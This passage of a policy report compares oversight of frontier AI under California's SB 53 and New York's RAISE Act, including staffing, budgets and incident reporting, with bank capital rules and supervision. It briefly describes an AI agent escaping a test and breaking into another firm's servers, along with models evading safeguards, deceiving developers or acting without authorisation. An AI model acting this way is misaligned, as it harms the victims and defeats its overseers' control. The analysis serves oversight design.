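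With a few dozen staff, the centre could probably check whether each company had kept a few clear promises, such as reporting its serious incidents on time. It could not both test new models and investigate every developer's internal safeguards. More money would help, but the centre would still lack rules about what companies must hand over and what happens if they refuse.

ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards. Buyers can compare the results even before the agency orders any change. If an AI developer breaks its promises under the pact, the centre can tell the White House but cannot fine the company, and the public may never find out.

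## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California and New York can take a frontier developer to court, which the federal testing centre cannot do. Both states rely mainly on disclosure. A developer writes its own safety rules, publishes them and reports serious accidents, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer conceals an accident or misleads the public.

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in 2026. It builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

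### What developers owe California

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). The table combines the summaries in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes.

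| Document | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including the abilities that the company treats as dangerous and its safeguards | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on each new model, with a summary of risk assessments | By the model's release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months | Cal OES, in confidence |
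| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Cal OES, in confidence |

Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but they need not write a framework or send the quarterly summaries.

An incident report can be very short. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require logs or test results. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

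Developers must also follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Cal OES receives the evidence, but according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

### New York's new office

New York's oversight office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT can impose some penalties itself. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it can also write rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

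New York requires largely the same documents as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a company can prepare one set for both states. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred or has good reason to believe it did.

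DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to pursue violations in court, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version of the law set these limits ten times higher, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day.

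### Money and posts

The governor's proposed budget for the year from July 2026 included ten posts and about $2.8 million for SB 53. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded that amount about every 22 minutes. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), dated 5 March, lists two posts and $618,000 for Cal OES, and eight posts and $2.2 million for the attorney general's Department of Justice. The agenda recommended leaving both items open, so the final sums may differ.

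Cal OES requested its two posts to set up channels for incident reports and risk summaries. Its request does not mention testing models or investigating companies. For comparison, the same budget proposed three posts and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan how to rescue pets during evacuations. The Legislature's estimate of SB 53's costs left out Cal OES because of late amendments to the bill.

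The agenda doesn't list salaries, but they can be roughly estimated from the funding per post, which is about $309,000 at Cal OES and $275,000 at the Department of Justice, including benefits and overheads. If benefits and overheads add 80% to salaries, as the Institute for Progress assumes for the federal centre, average pay would be about $150,000 to $170,000. That is a little over a third of Anthropic's average cash cost per employee. Actual pay could be lower, because the funding may also have to cover software and outside experts.

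California pays for this work from its General Fund, which is mostly tax revenue. New York instead charges large developers assessments towards the cost of oversight. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes these assessments as pro rata shares of the office's costs.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, just over three months before enforcement was due to start. The deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Neither Spangler nor EconoTimes gives DIGIT's budget, number of posts or pay. James has chosen Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her own office, to lead the enforcement unit, which was hiring in November.

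### From an incident to a penalty

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Californian company and broke into another firm's servers, much as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the company's lawyers would first have to decide whether the law required a report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California requires a report when a loss of control causes injury or major property damage, or when a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. New York's law covers models that deceive their developers, but only outside an evaluation and only if the deception increases catastrophic risk. A company could therefore argue that neither law covers a break-in that happens during a test and causes no injuries and little damage.

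If the company decides not to report, the state may never learn about the decision. If the company does report, officials have to work through several more steps.

| Step | Skill needed | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an unreported incident | Following up tips from staff, victims and researchers | A channel for public reports, but no known investigators | A channel for public reports and a whistleblower portal |
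| Judge how urgent a report is | Emergency management and knowledge of AI agents | Strong on emergencies and cybersecurity; two AI posts proposed | A compliance specialist; other staff unknown |
| Reconstruct what happened | Engineers who can read logs and rerun the model | No posts proposed for this at Cal OES | Unknown |
| Prove a violation in court | Litigators and expert witnesses | Eight posts proposed | New unit, still hiring |

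Cal OES is better suited to the second step than its two posts suggest. It has 1,914 positions in the proposed budget and oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so it knows how to warn the victims of a cyberattack and coordinate a response. But a report may describe an agent that is still running, or a weakness that other companies' models share, and only someone who understands how the agents work would recognise this.

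The third step is the weakest. Officials who receive a report only a few sentences long would need to ask for more evidence and know what to ask for. They could ask the federal centre for help, but the centre is small and has no duty to help them.

To enforce SB 53, the attorney general must prove that a company filed a report late or not at all, made a false statement, or failed to follow its own framework. An escaped AI agent is not in itself a violation. A missed deadline is fairly easy to prove, but to show that a company broke its framework, the state must establish both what happened inside the company and what the framework required. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, even a very capable investigator may find nothing to enforce.

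In the same budget, the Department of Justice asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and outside consultants to enforce the law on online gambling. It expected them to litigate one or two cases at a time, each taking about three years. At that ratio, the eight SB 53 posts could support roughly three to five cases at once. If someone else finds the violations, that may be enough for the few companies that train frontier models.

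A $1 million fine cannot on its own deter a violation worth more than that to the company, no matter how many investigators the state hires. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The total penalty could be higher if a court counts each missed report or false statement as a separate violation. Publicity may deter a company more than the fine, especially a listed company whose investors could sue over misleading statements.

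### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed assessment of California's SB 53 so far. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies, which hold much of the expertise, disclose how they manage risks, so that later laws can rest on better information.

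Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois and call it a critical first step. Its adoption elsewhere shows that legislators find the approach attractive, but a case in which officials discovered a risk through a report would be stronger evidence that it works.

They are less satisfied with the checking. They write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The state also has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Detailed frameworks would make the attorney general's job easier, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a specific promise, but they would also take more skill to review.

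The careers of the study's contributors show how California competes for expertise. A University of Oxford researcher who helped write the study now works at Cal OES, so the office has gained at least one person who knows the law well. Another contributor has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI. According to Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so the state's agencies recruit in the same local market as the companies they oversee.

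### Whether outside readers can replace inspectors

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it needs few officials because other people do much of the reading. Once a company publishes its framework, researchers can criticise weak promises, journalists can compare it with the company's conduct, and rivals can point out implausible claims. These readers can also report contradictions to the attorney general, since false statements are banned. Both states can benefit, because a flaw found in one state's documents will usually appear in the other's.

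This works well for some questions. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, changed it without giving a reason or released a model without a transparency report. Outside researchers can also test a released model and compare the results with the company's account. METR already does this kind of work.

The counterargument is that outsiders cannot check the things that matter most: whether a company ran its tests as described, what its unreleased models did, and how many incidents it decided not to report. Readers can judge a company's promises from the public documents, but most of the evidence on whether it kept them stays inside the company.

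SB 53 makes this problem worse by keeping the most revealing documents confidential. There are good reasons for this, since an incident report could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. But it means researchers and journalists can help the state review only the public documents. State employees have to review the incident reports and quarterly risk summaries without that help, and California proposed just two posts at the office that receives them.

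Sharing the confidential reports among states would help a little. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. One capable analyst could then serve several states, but would still be relying on the company's own account.

Employees can see the logs and the unreleased models, which makes them the best substitute outsiders have for an inspector. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers the law protects. In September 2026 James publicised a portal where technology workers in New York can report dangerous or illegal AI development. A useful tip could save an investigator weeks of searching, but state staff still have to judge whether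 it is true.

California's government has concluded that disclosure is not enough. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed laws to certify private organisations that verify AI safety and to register AI auditors. In November his administration proposed that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The administration also wants the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

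These powers would change the staffing problem. Private testers could do much of the routine checking, but an official deciding on a shutdown might have only hours to judge the reassurances of a company that knew far more about the model. A mistake in either direction could be very damaging. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

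## Bank capital rules that rely on banks' own risk models

Large banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital the law requires them to hold. This is the closest parallel in finance to an AI overseer accepting a developer's own safety evaluation. Researchers can also compare the banks' estimates with the defaults recorded afterward.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. It absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail. But banks prefer to hold less, because each euro of capital then supports more lending.

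### Why supervisors accept internal models

Supervisors from the main economies meet in Basel, Switzerland, to agree international rules on bank capital, which each country then writes into its own law. The first set, Basel I, dates from 1988 and sorted loans into a few broad groups. A loan to a company normally required capital equal to 8% of the loan, whether the company was very safe or close to failure. Riskier companies pay more interest, so a bank could earn more by lending to them without holding more capital.

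Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to remove that incentive by matching the capital required for each loan to its risk. Banks could keep a standard approach much like the old one or apply to use their own statistical models of risk, called internal models. Supervisors set the formula for converting risk into capital, but banks supplied the inputs. In the simpler version, a bank estimated only the probability that each borrower would default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

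*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors approved the models. A bank submitted a plan for moving its loans to the new approach, one portfolio at a time, within five years. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years, which made it harder to build a model just for the supervisor. Once the supervisor was satisfied, the whole portfolio switched permanently. The bank then had to check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults.

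Applying to use internal models was expensive, and only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study did so. Many banks with internal models have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. Supervisors lacked the resources to examine all the models at once, which delayed some approvals.

### What an optimistic estimate is worth

The formula aims to give a bank enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out for loans to companies. In slightly rearranged form, the capital required per euro lent is:

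K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

- PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default within a year.
- LGD is the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default.
- M is the length of the loan in years.
- N is the standard normal distribution function, and G is its inverse.
- R measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the wider economy. For large companies it is very nearly 0.12 × (1 + e^(−50 × PD)).
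- b adjusts for the length of the loan and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical unsecured loan of €10 million to a large company for two and a half years. In this example, the bank would lose 45% of the loan if the company defaulted, which is the standard value in the simpler version of the rules.

| Step | Estimated default probability of 1% | Estimated default probability of 0.5% |
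|---|---|---|
| Probability of default in a once-in-a-thousand-years downturn | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that downturn, as a share of the loan | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Minus the average yearly loss, which the bank should cover from its income and reserves | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Multiplied by the adjustment for the length of the loan | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Required capital, as a share of the loan | 7.39% | 5.57% |
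| Required capital | €739,000 | €557,000 |

By halving its estimate, the bank reduces the capital it needs for this loan by €182,000, or about a quarter. It could then lend a third more with the original amount of capital. Under the standard approach, it would need €800,000 of capital whatever it thought of the borrower.

Supervisors often express the requirement as risk-weighted assets, which are 12.5 times the required capital. At the 1% estimate, this loan adds about €9.2 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

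The Basel Committee chose the strict one-in-a-thousand standard partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. This margin works well if some estimates are too high and others too low, but it offers much less protection if most are too low.

### Evidence that banks underestimate their own risks

Germany's gradual switch to internal models allowed a good test of whether banks understate risk in their estimates. For several years, the same bank's estimates determined its capital requirements for some loans but not for others, where its models were still awaiting approval. Behn and colleagues studied both kinds of loans from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

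The main comparison covers companies that borrowed from two such banks at once, where one loan had switched to the new approach and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the same company's probability of default, so their estimates should have been similar. The estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not. For a borrower with the median estimate, correcting this gap would raise required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

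Later defaults suggest that the lower estimates were wrong. For loans under the new approach, the banks predicted that an average of 1.8% would default, and 2.6% did. For loans still awaiting approval, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The 2008–2009 recession does not fully explain this, because the banks underestimated defaults under the new approach in every year of the study, including during the recovery.

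The banks underestimated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where a small reduction in estimated risk lowers the capital required by the formula the most. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the loans under the new approach.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of those predicted | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the banks' estimates | The same, using actual defaults |
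|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

The banks may have known that their estimates were too low. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on the others, according to rates that the researchers inferred from a smaller set of loans. A more innocent explanation, with the same effect on the bank's safety, is that a bank tends to win customers whose risk its model underestimates, because it offers them the best terms. That would fit the finding that the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it.

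Supervisors were short of information as well as time. They examined each model separately, which left them fewer loans in which to detect a pattern, and they could not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud and offer no evidence of regulatory capture.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares different banks' risk estimates for the same loans, using reports that 15 large banks sent to US regulators between 2010 and 2013, covering 7,569 borrowers. For each loan, the paper measures how far each bank's estimate of the default probability was from the median reported estimate. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

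Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of default probability. When a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. The link was weaker for listed companies, where more public information exists and banks have less room for judgement.

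This study cannot show which bank was right, because it compares the banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults. If all the banks were too optimistic, the median would be too. Some banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. A general taste for risk does not explain the pattern well, because the same bank's estimates also fell when its capital fell. The journal version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same main conclusion.

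Trading losses test a bank's risk model faster than loan defaults do. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies reports an estimate of the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate about 0.63 times a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often losses exceeded the estimates at 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

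The banks' risk estimates failed an average of 0.54 times a quarter. The average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007–2009, so the estimates were least reliable when supervisors most needed them. They also failed more often after a bank had lost capital. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital ratio led to 1.17 more failures in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall average.

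A bank's models might simply have become less accurate at the same time as it lost capital. To distinguish this from deliberate underestimation, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate five or more times in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with four of these failures therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many failures in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply at that point, although the small number of banks makes the size of the effect uncertain.

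Banks' incentives probably lowered their risk estimates, since the studies found larger errors where a bank had more to gain. The German study is the most informative for AI oversight because the estimates were too low even though supervisors had approved the models.

### What a well-staffed review found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review of those banks' internal models in 2016. About 100 staff took part, according to Behn and colleagues. The review included 200 on-site inspections at 65 banks, and the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious.

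After reviewing banks' risk models, the ECB prepared 253 legally binding decisions, 74% of which restricted the use of a model or required changes to its results. It estimated that the review would raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models inspected. At the basic requirement of 8%, that amounts to about €22 billion of extra capital. The ECB (2021) attributed the increase to banks holding more risk than they had previously estimated.

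Some of the 12% increase had causes other than deliberate optimism. Some deficiencies arose because the rules were unclear or national authorities had interpreted them differently, and part of the increase came from model changes that the ECB approved during the review. The ECB chose the loan models that were largest or seemed weakest, so 12% may be too high an estimate for the models it did not inspect.

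Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors would solve the problem, because banks change their behaviour once a measure determines how much capital they must hold. The review is evidence against the strongest version of that view, because inspectors with enough time, full access to records and the power to impose changes found large errors and corrected them. But banks had been using the first of these models for about nine years when the review began, and they still had an incentive to produce low estimates after the inspectors left. An AI regulator would have to work much faster, because developers replace their models within months.

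### The case for internal models and the output floor

If supervisors abolished internal models, banks would again have a reason to choose the riskiest borrowers in each group. Supervisors would also lose useful information. In the German study, the approved models' estimates were too low overall, but they predicted which borrowers would default slightly better than models awaiting approval did. A developer's safety test could have the same weakness, correctly showing that a new AI model is more dangerous than the last while understating the danger of both.

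Internal models can also improve how banks manage risk, because a bank has to collect data on past defaults and check its predictions every year. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, with restrictions on some, and argued that good models leave banks better prepared for economic shocks. Behn and colleagues found that banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies they rated as safe. They do not judge whether the benefits of the reform outweighed its drawbacks.

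Rule-makers still let banks use internal models but limited how much a bank can gain from them. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms bar banks from using an estimated default probability below 0.05% for most loans. They also introduced an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025.

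For a bank whose loans all resembled the €10 million example, the floor would raise the capital required under the optimistic estimate by only €23,000 per loan, from €557,000 to €580,000. The bank would still save €159,000 per loan compared with the 1% estimate. The floor would have a much larger effect on the safest quarter of German loans, raising capital from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. It therefore prevents extreme optimism but leaves a bank most of the gain from moderate optimism. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank can also use very low estimates for some loans without having to hold more capital, if its estimates for other loans are high enough.

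A capital floor suits an overseer with few specialists because it limits the damage from a flawed risk model even if nobody finds the flaw. But a bank whose loans really are very safe must hold more capital than their risk justifies, which brings back some of the old incentive to lend to riskier companies. An equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's own tests found.

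### How far the parallel with AI holds

Banks and AI developers both know more than their overseers, choose many details of their own tests and benefit from a reassuring result. Almost any reduction in a bank's risk estimate lets it hold less capital, but a developer's safety rules more often depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. The developer is therefore most tempted to skew a result when the model is close to that threshold. Overseers with little staff time could concentrate their own tests on those cases.

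The greatest difference between bank and AI oversight is in the record of outcomes. A bank that predicts a 1% annual default rate on 10,000 similar loans expects about 100 defaults a year. If the true rate is 2%, about 200 borrowers will default. Supervisors will soon see the extra defaults, though they may need several years to rule out a bad economy as the cause.

Suppose a developer estimates that its models have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is one in 100. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the developer's estimate and 90% at the true rate. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the estimate was accurate.

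Some AI risks do leave a record that overseers could use in the same way. A developer could predict before release how often users will get past a model's safeguards, or how often an agent will take unauthorised actions, and an overseer could compare the prediction with what happened. The overseer could also have several organisations test the same model and see whose results are consistently the most favourable, a comparison the American data allowed for loans. As with the German interest rates, it could also look at how a company behaves when its own money or security is at stake. If a developer reports that an agent is safe but doesn't let it work unsupervised on the company's own systems, the overseer has reason to ask why.

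Supervisors limited the use of banks' own models where data was scarce, and this is the most relevant precedent for the rarest and most serious AI harms. Large companies and other banks seldom default, and the ECB found that some banks struggled to find representative data on their losses from these defaults. The reformed Basel rules no longer let banks use their own estimates of those losses for some loans to such borrowers. They also end the use of internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, human error and failed systems.

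## What happens to banks when examiners are scarce

The European Central Bank's review of internal models showed that a team of about 100, with full access to banks' records, could find large errors, but it did not show how banks behave when examiners are scarce. The best evidence on that comes from the United States, where the number of examiners has sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to the banks.

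### What examiners do and why simple comparisons mislead

A bank examiner reads a bank's accounts and internal reports, judges the quality of its loans and meets its managers. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how the job has widened since the early 1990s, from a yearly check on loans to a continuing review of how the bank manages its risks. Supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5. When they identify a weakness, they usually send the bank a confidential finding that describes the problem and sets a timetable for fixing it. If the bank does not fix the problem, they can issue a public order, restrict the bank's growth and dividends, or fine it.

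Banks that get more attention from examiners often look worse than banks that get less, because supervisors send examiners where they expect trouble. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) found that Federal Reserve staff spent more than three times as many hours on banks rated 4 or 5 as on banks rated 1. Even among banks of similar size and rating, a simple comparison showed almost no link between supervisory hours and whether a bank had failed or was rated 4 or 5 a year later.

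Eisenbach and colleagues then isolated differences in hours that weren't caused by a bank's own risk. Some small, healthy banks, for example, need an examination only every two years, so the hours spent on them rise and fall on a fixed schedule. From these differences, they estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. The extra hours made almost no difference at banks with the best rating, but cut the chance by about 8 points at banks rated 3 or worse.

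### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In September 1983, a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved its office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. It was one of 12 such offices and oversaw the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) treats the move as a natural experiment because the reasons for it were unrelated to the health of the district's S&Ls. The official reason was better transport. Texas had also wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move until their influence weakened.

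Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they shared almost 500 savings and loans (S&Ls), whereas later in the decade a supervisor normally handled no more than three. A government-wide drive to reduce staff slowed the hiring of replacements.

A separate group of examiners, employed by Washington, kept checking the S&Ls' books, but the number of examinations fell by 28% and most now lasted less than a day. These examiners could not challenge the value of a loan or ask for corrections. That was the supervisors' job, and the district had lost most of its supervisors.

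Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered S&Ls in the ninth district with those in the rest of the country from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. All of them faced the same federal rules. The main measure was the share of assets in commercial property, land development, construction and property subsidiaries, which laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had made easier for S&Ls to enter. The basic calculation is:

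Effect = (change in the risky share in the ninth district) − (change in the risky share elsewhere)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced S&Ls everywhere, such as national interest rates. The result would be misleading if the ninth district had already been on a different trend, but the risky share followed parallel trends in the two groups before the move.

| Outcome | Ninth district after the move, relative to elsewhere |
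|---|---|
| Share of assets in risky property investments | 3.5 to 5 points higher on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in total assets | 15–21% more |
| Reported capital ratio | 0.2–0.4 points higher |
| Capital ratio without accounting devices | About 1 point lower |

The last two rows show the danger of relying on a company's own reports. The S&Ls used accounting devices to hide a fall in their real capital, which made them appear to have become safer. They had little capital to lose, since the industry's reported capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets in the mid-1980s.

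The timing also suggests that supervision was the cause. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the increase in risky investment stopped. The visiting staff knew nothing about the individual S&Ls beforehand, so a lack of local knowledge was not the main problem.

Falling oil prices are the most obvious rival explanation, because Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. But S&Ls in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Commercial banks in the ninth district operated in the same economy as the S&Ls but had different supervisors, and they showed no similar increase in risk.

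Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors led to about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They calculated this indirectly, by measuring how much risky investments and weak capital raised the odds of failure in other districts and applying the result to the extra risk in the ninth district. The chance of failure there rose by about 5 percentage points, and the average elsewhere was 26%.

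Failures in the ninth district also cost more, by about 30% of the failed institution's assets after adjusting for differences in the S&Ls and their local economies. Failed S&Ls there were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed, so officials had apparently let them stay open longer. The evidence on costs is weaker than the evidence on risk-taking because it does not compare the district with its own record before the move. A regional slump could explain part of the difference, although failed commercial banks in the district did not clearly cost more than those elsewhere.

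The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same main conclusions. Both versions describe an extreme case, in which supervision almost disappeared just as a thinly capitalised industry was moving into unfamiliar business. They are therefore much weaker evidence about what would happen if a well-staffed agency lost a tenth of its people.

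### Smaller differences in supervision

Boundaries drawn under a 1913 law still cause similar banks to receive different amounts of supervision. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional Reserve Banks supervises the banks based in its district and gives extra attention to the largest. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion could therefore rank near the top by size in St Louis but far down in New York.

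Hirtle and colleagues matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks received about twice as many supervisory hours. Between 1991 and 2014, their share of bad loans was about 25% lower than that of their matches, and their earnings fluctuated about 40% less. The differences were largest when the banking industry was in trouble.

The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly than the banks they were matched with, so they did not become safer simply by lending less. Their capital ratios were also about the same, so an overseer who looked only at capital would have missed the benefit of supervision.

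This comparison is less reliable than the one based on the move to Dallas. A bank that ranks near the top of its district may have advantages that the matching failed to capture, such as loyal local customers. The difference in bad loans is also significant only at the 10% level. The largest banks had no suitable matches and dropped out of the sample, so the results apply to banks with less than about $100 billion in assets. The journal version (2020) reports the same pattern.

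Banks also seem to behave differently when their supervisors are farther away. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. Banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same area at the same time. The regulator chose which offices to close, so the closures were probably less random than the resignations in Little Rock, but comparing the affected banks with others nearby reduces that problem.

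In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of supervisors being close to banks outweigh any conflicts of interest. Kwak's account of cultural capture suggests that local supervisors might grow too friendly with the banks they visit. The 2017 finding therefore supports placing overseers near the companies they examine, provided that somebody also watches for conflicts.

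### What a fixed number of hours costs

An hour spent on one bank is an hour taken from another. Eisenbach and colleagues built a model of how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisors' time, using records from 1998 to 2014 for about 770 banks with at least $1 billion in assets. In simplified form, a bank's chance of severe stress in the following year is:

P = N(r − γ × ln(H ÷ A^α))

Here r is the bank's riskiness, H the hours spent supervising it, A its assets, γ the effectiveness of supervision, and N the standard normal distribution function. The parameter α determines how quickly the hours needed grow with the bank's size. Eisenbach and colleagues put it at about 0.6, so a bank twice as large needs only about 1.5 times as many hours for the same protection.

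Bank supervisors have a fixed total of hours, which they divide among banks to keep the chances of distress low, giving some banks more weight than others. Eisenbach (2016), writing on a New York Fed blog, reports that when many banks are in trouble at once, supervisors take hours from small banks and leave large banks' hours unchanged. An AI regulator with a few dozen specialists would also have to choose which developers to supervise less if an accident at one developer occupied most of its specialists.

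After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted attention towards large banks. For banks of a given size and risk, supervisory hours rose by about 90% at those with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by about 20% at smaller ones. The model suggests that risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones. The shift could still have been sensible, because the failure of a large bank does more damage.

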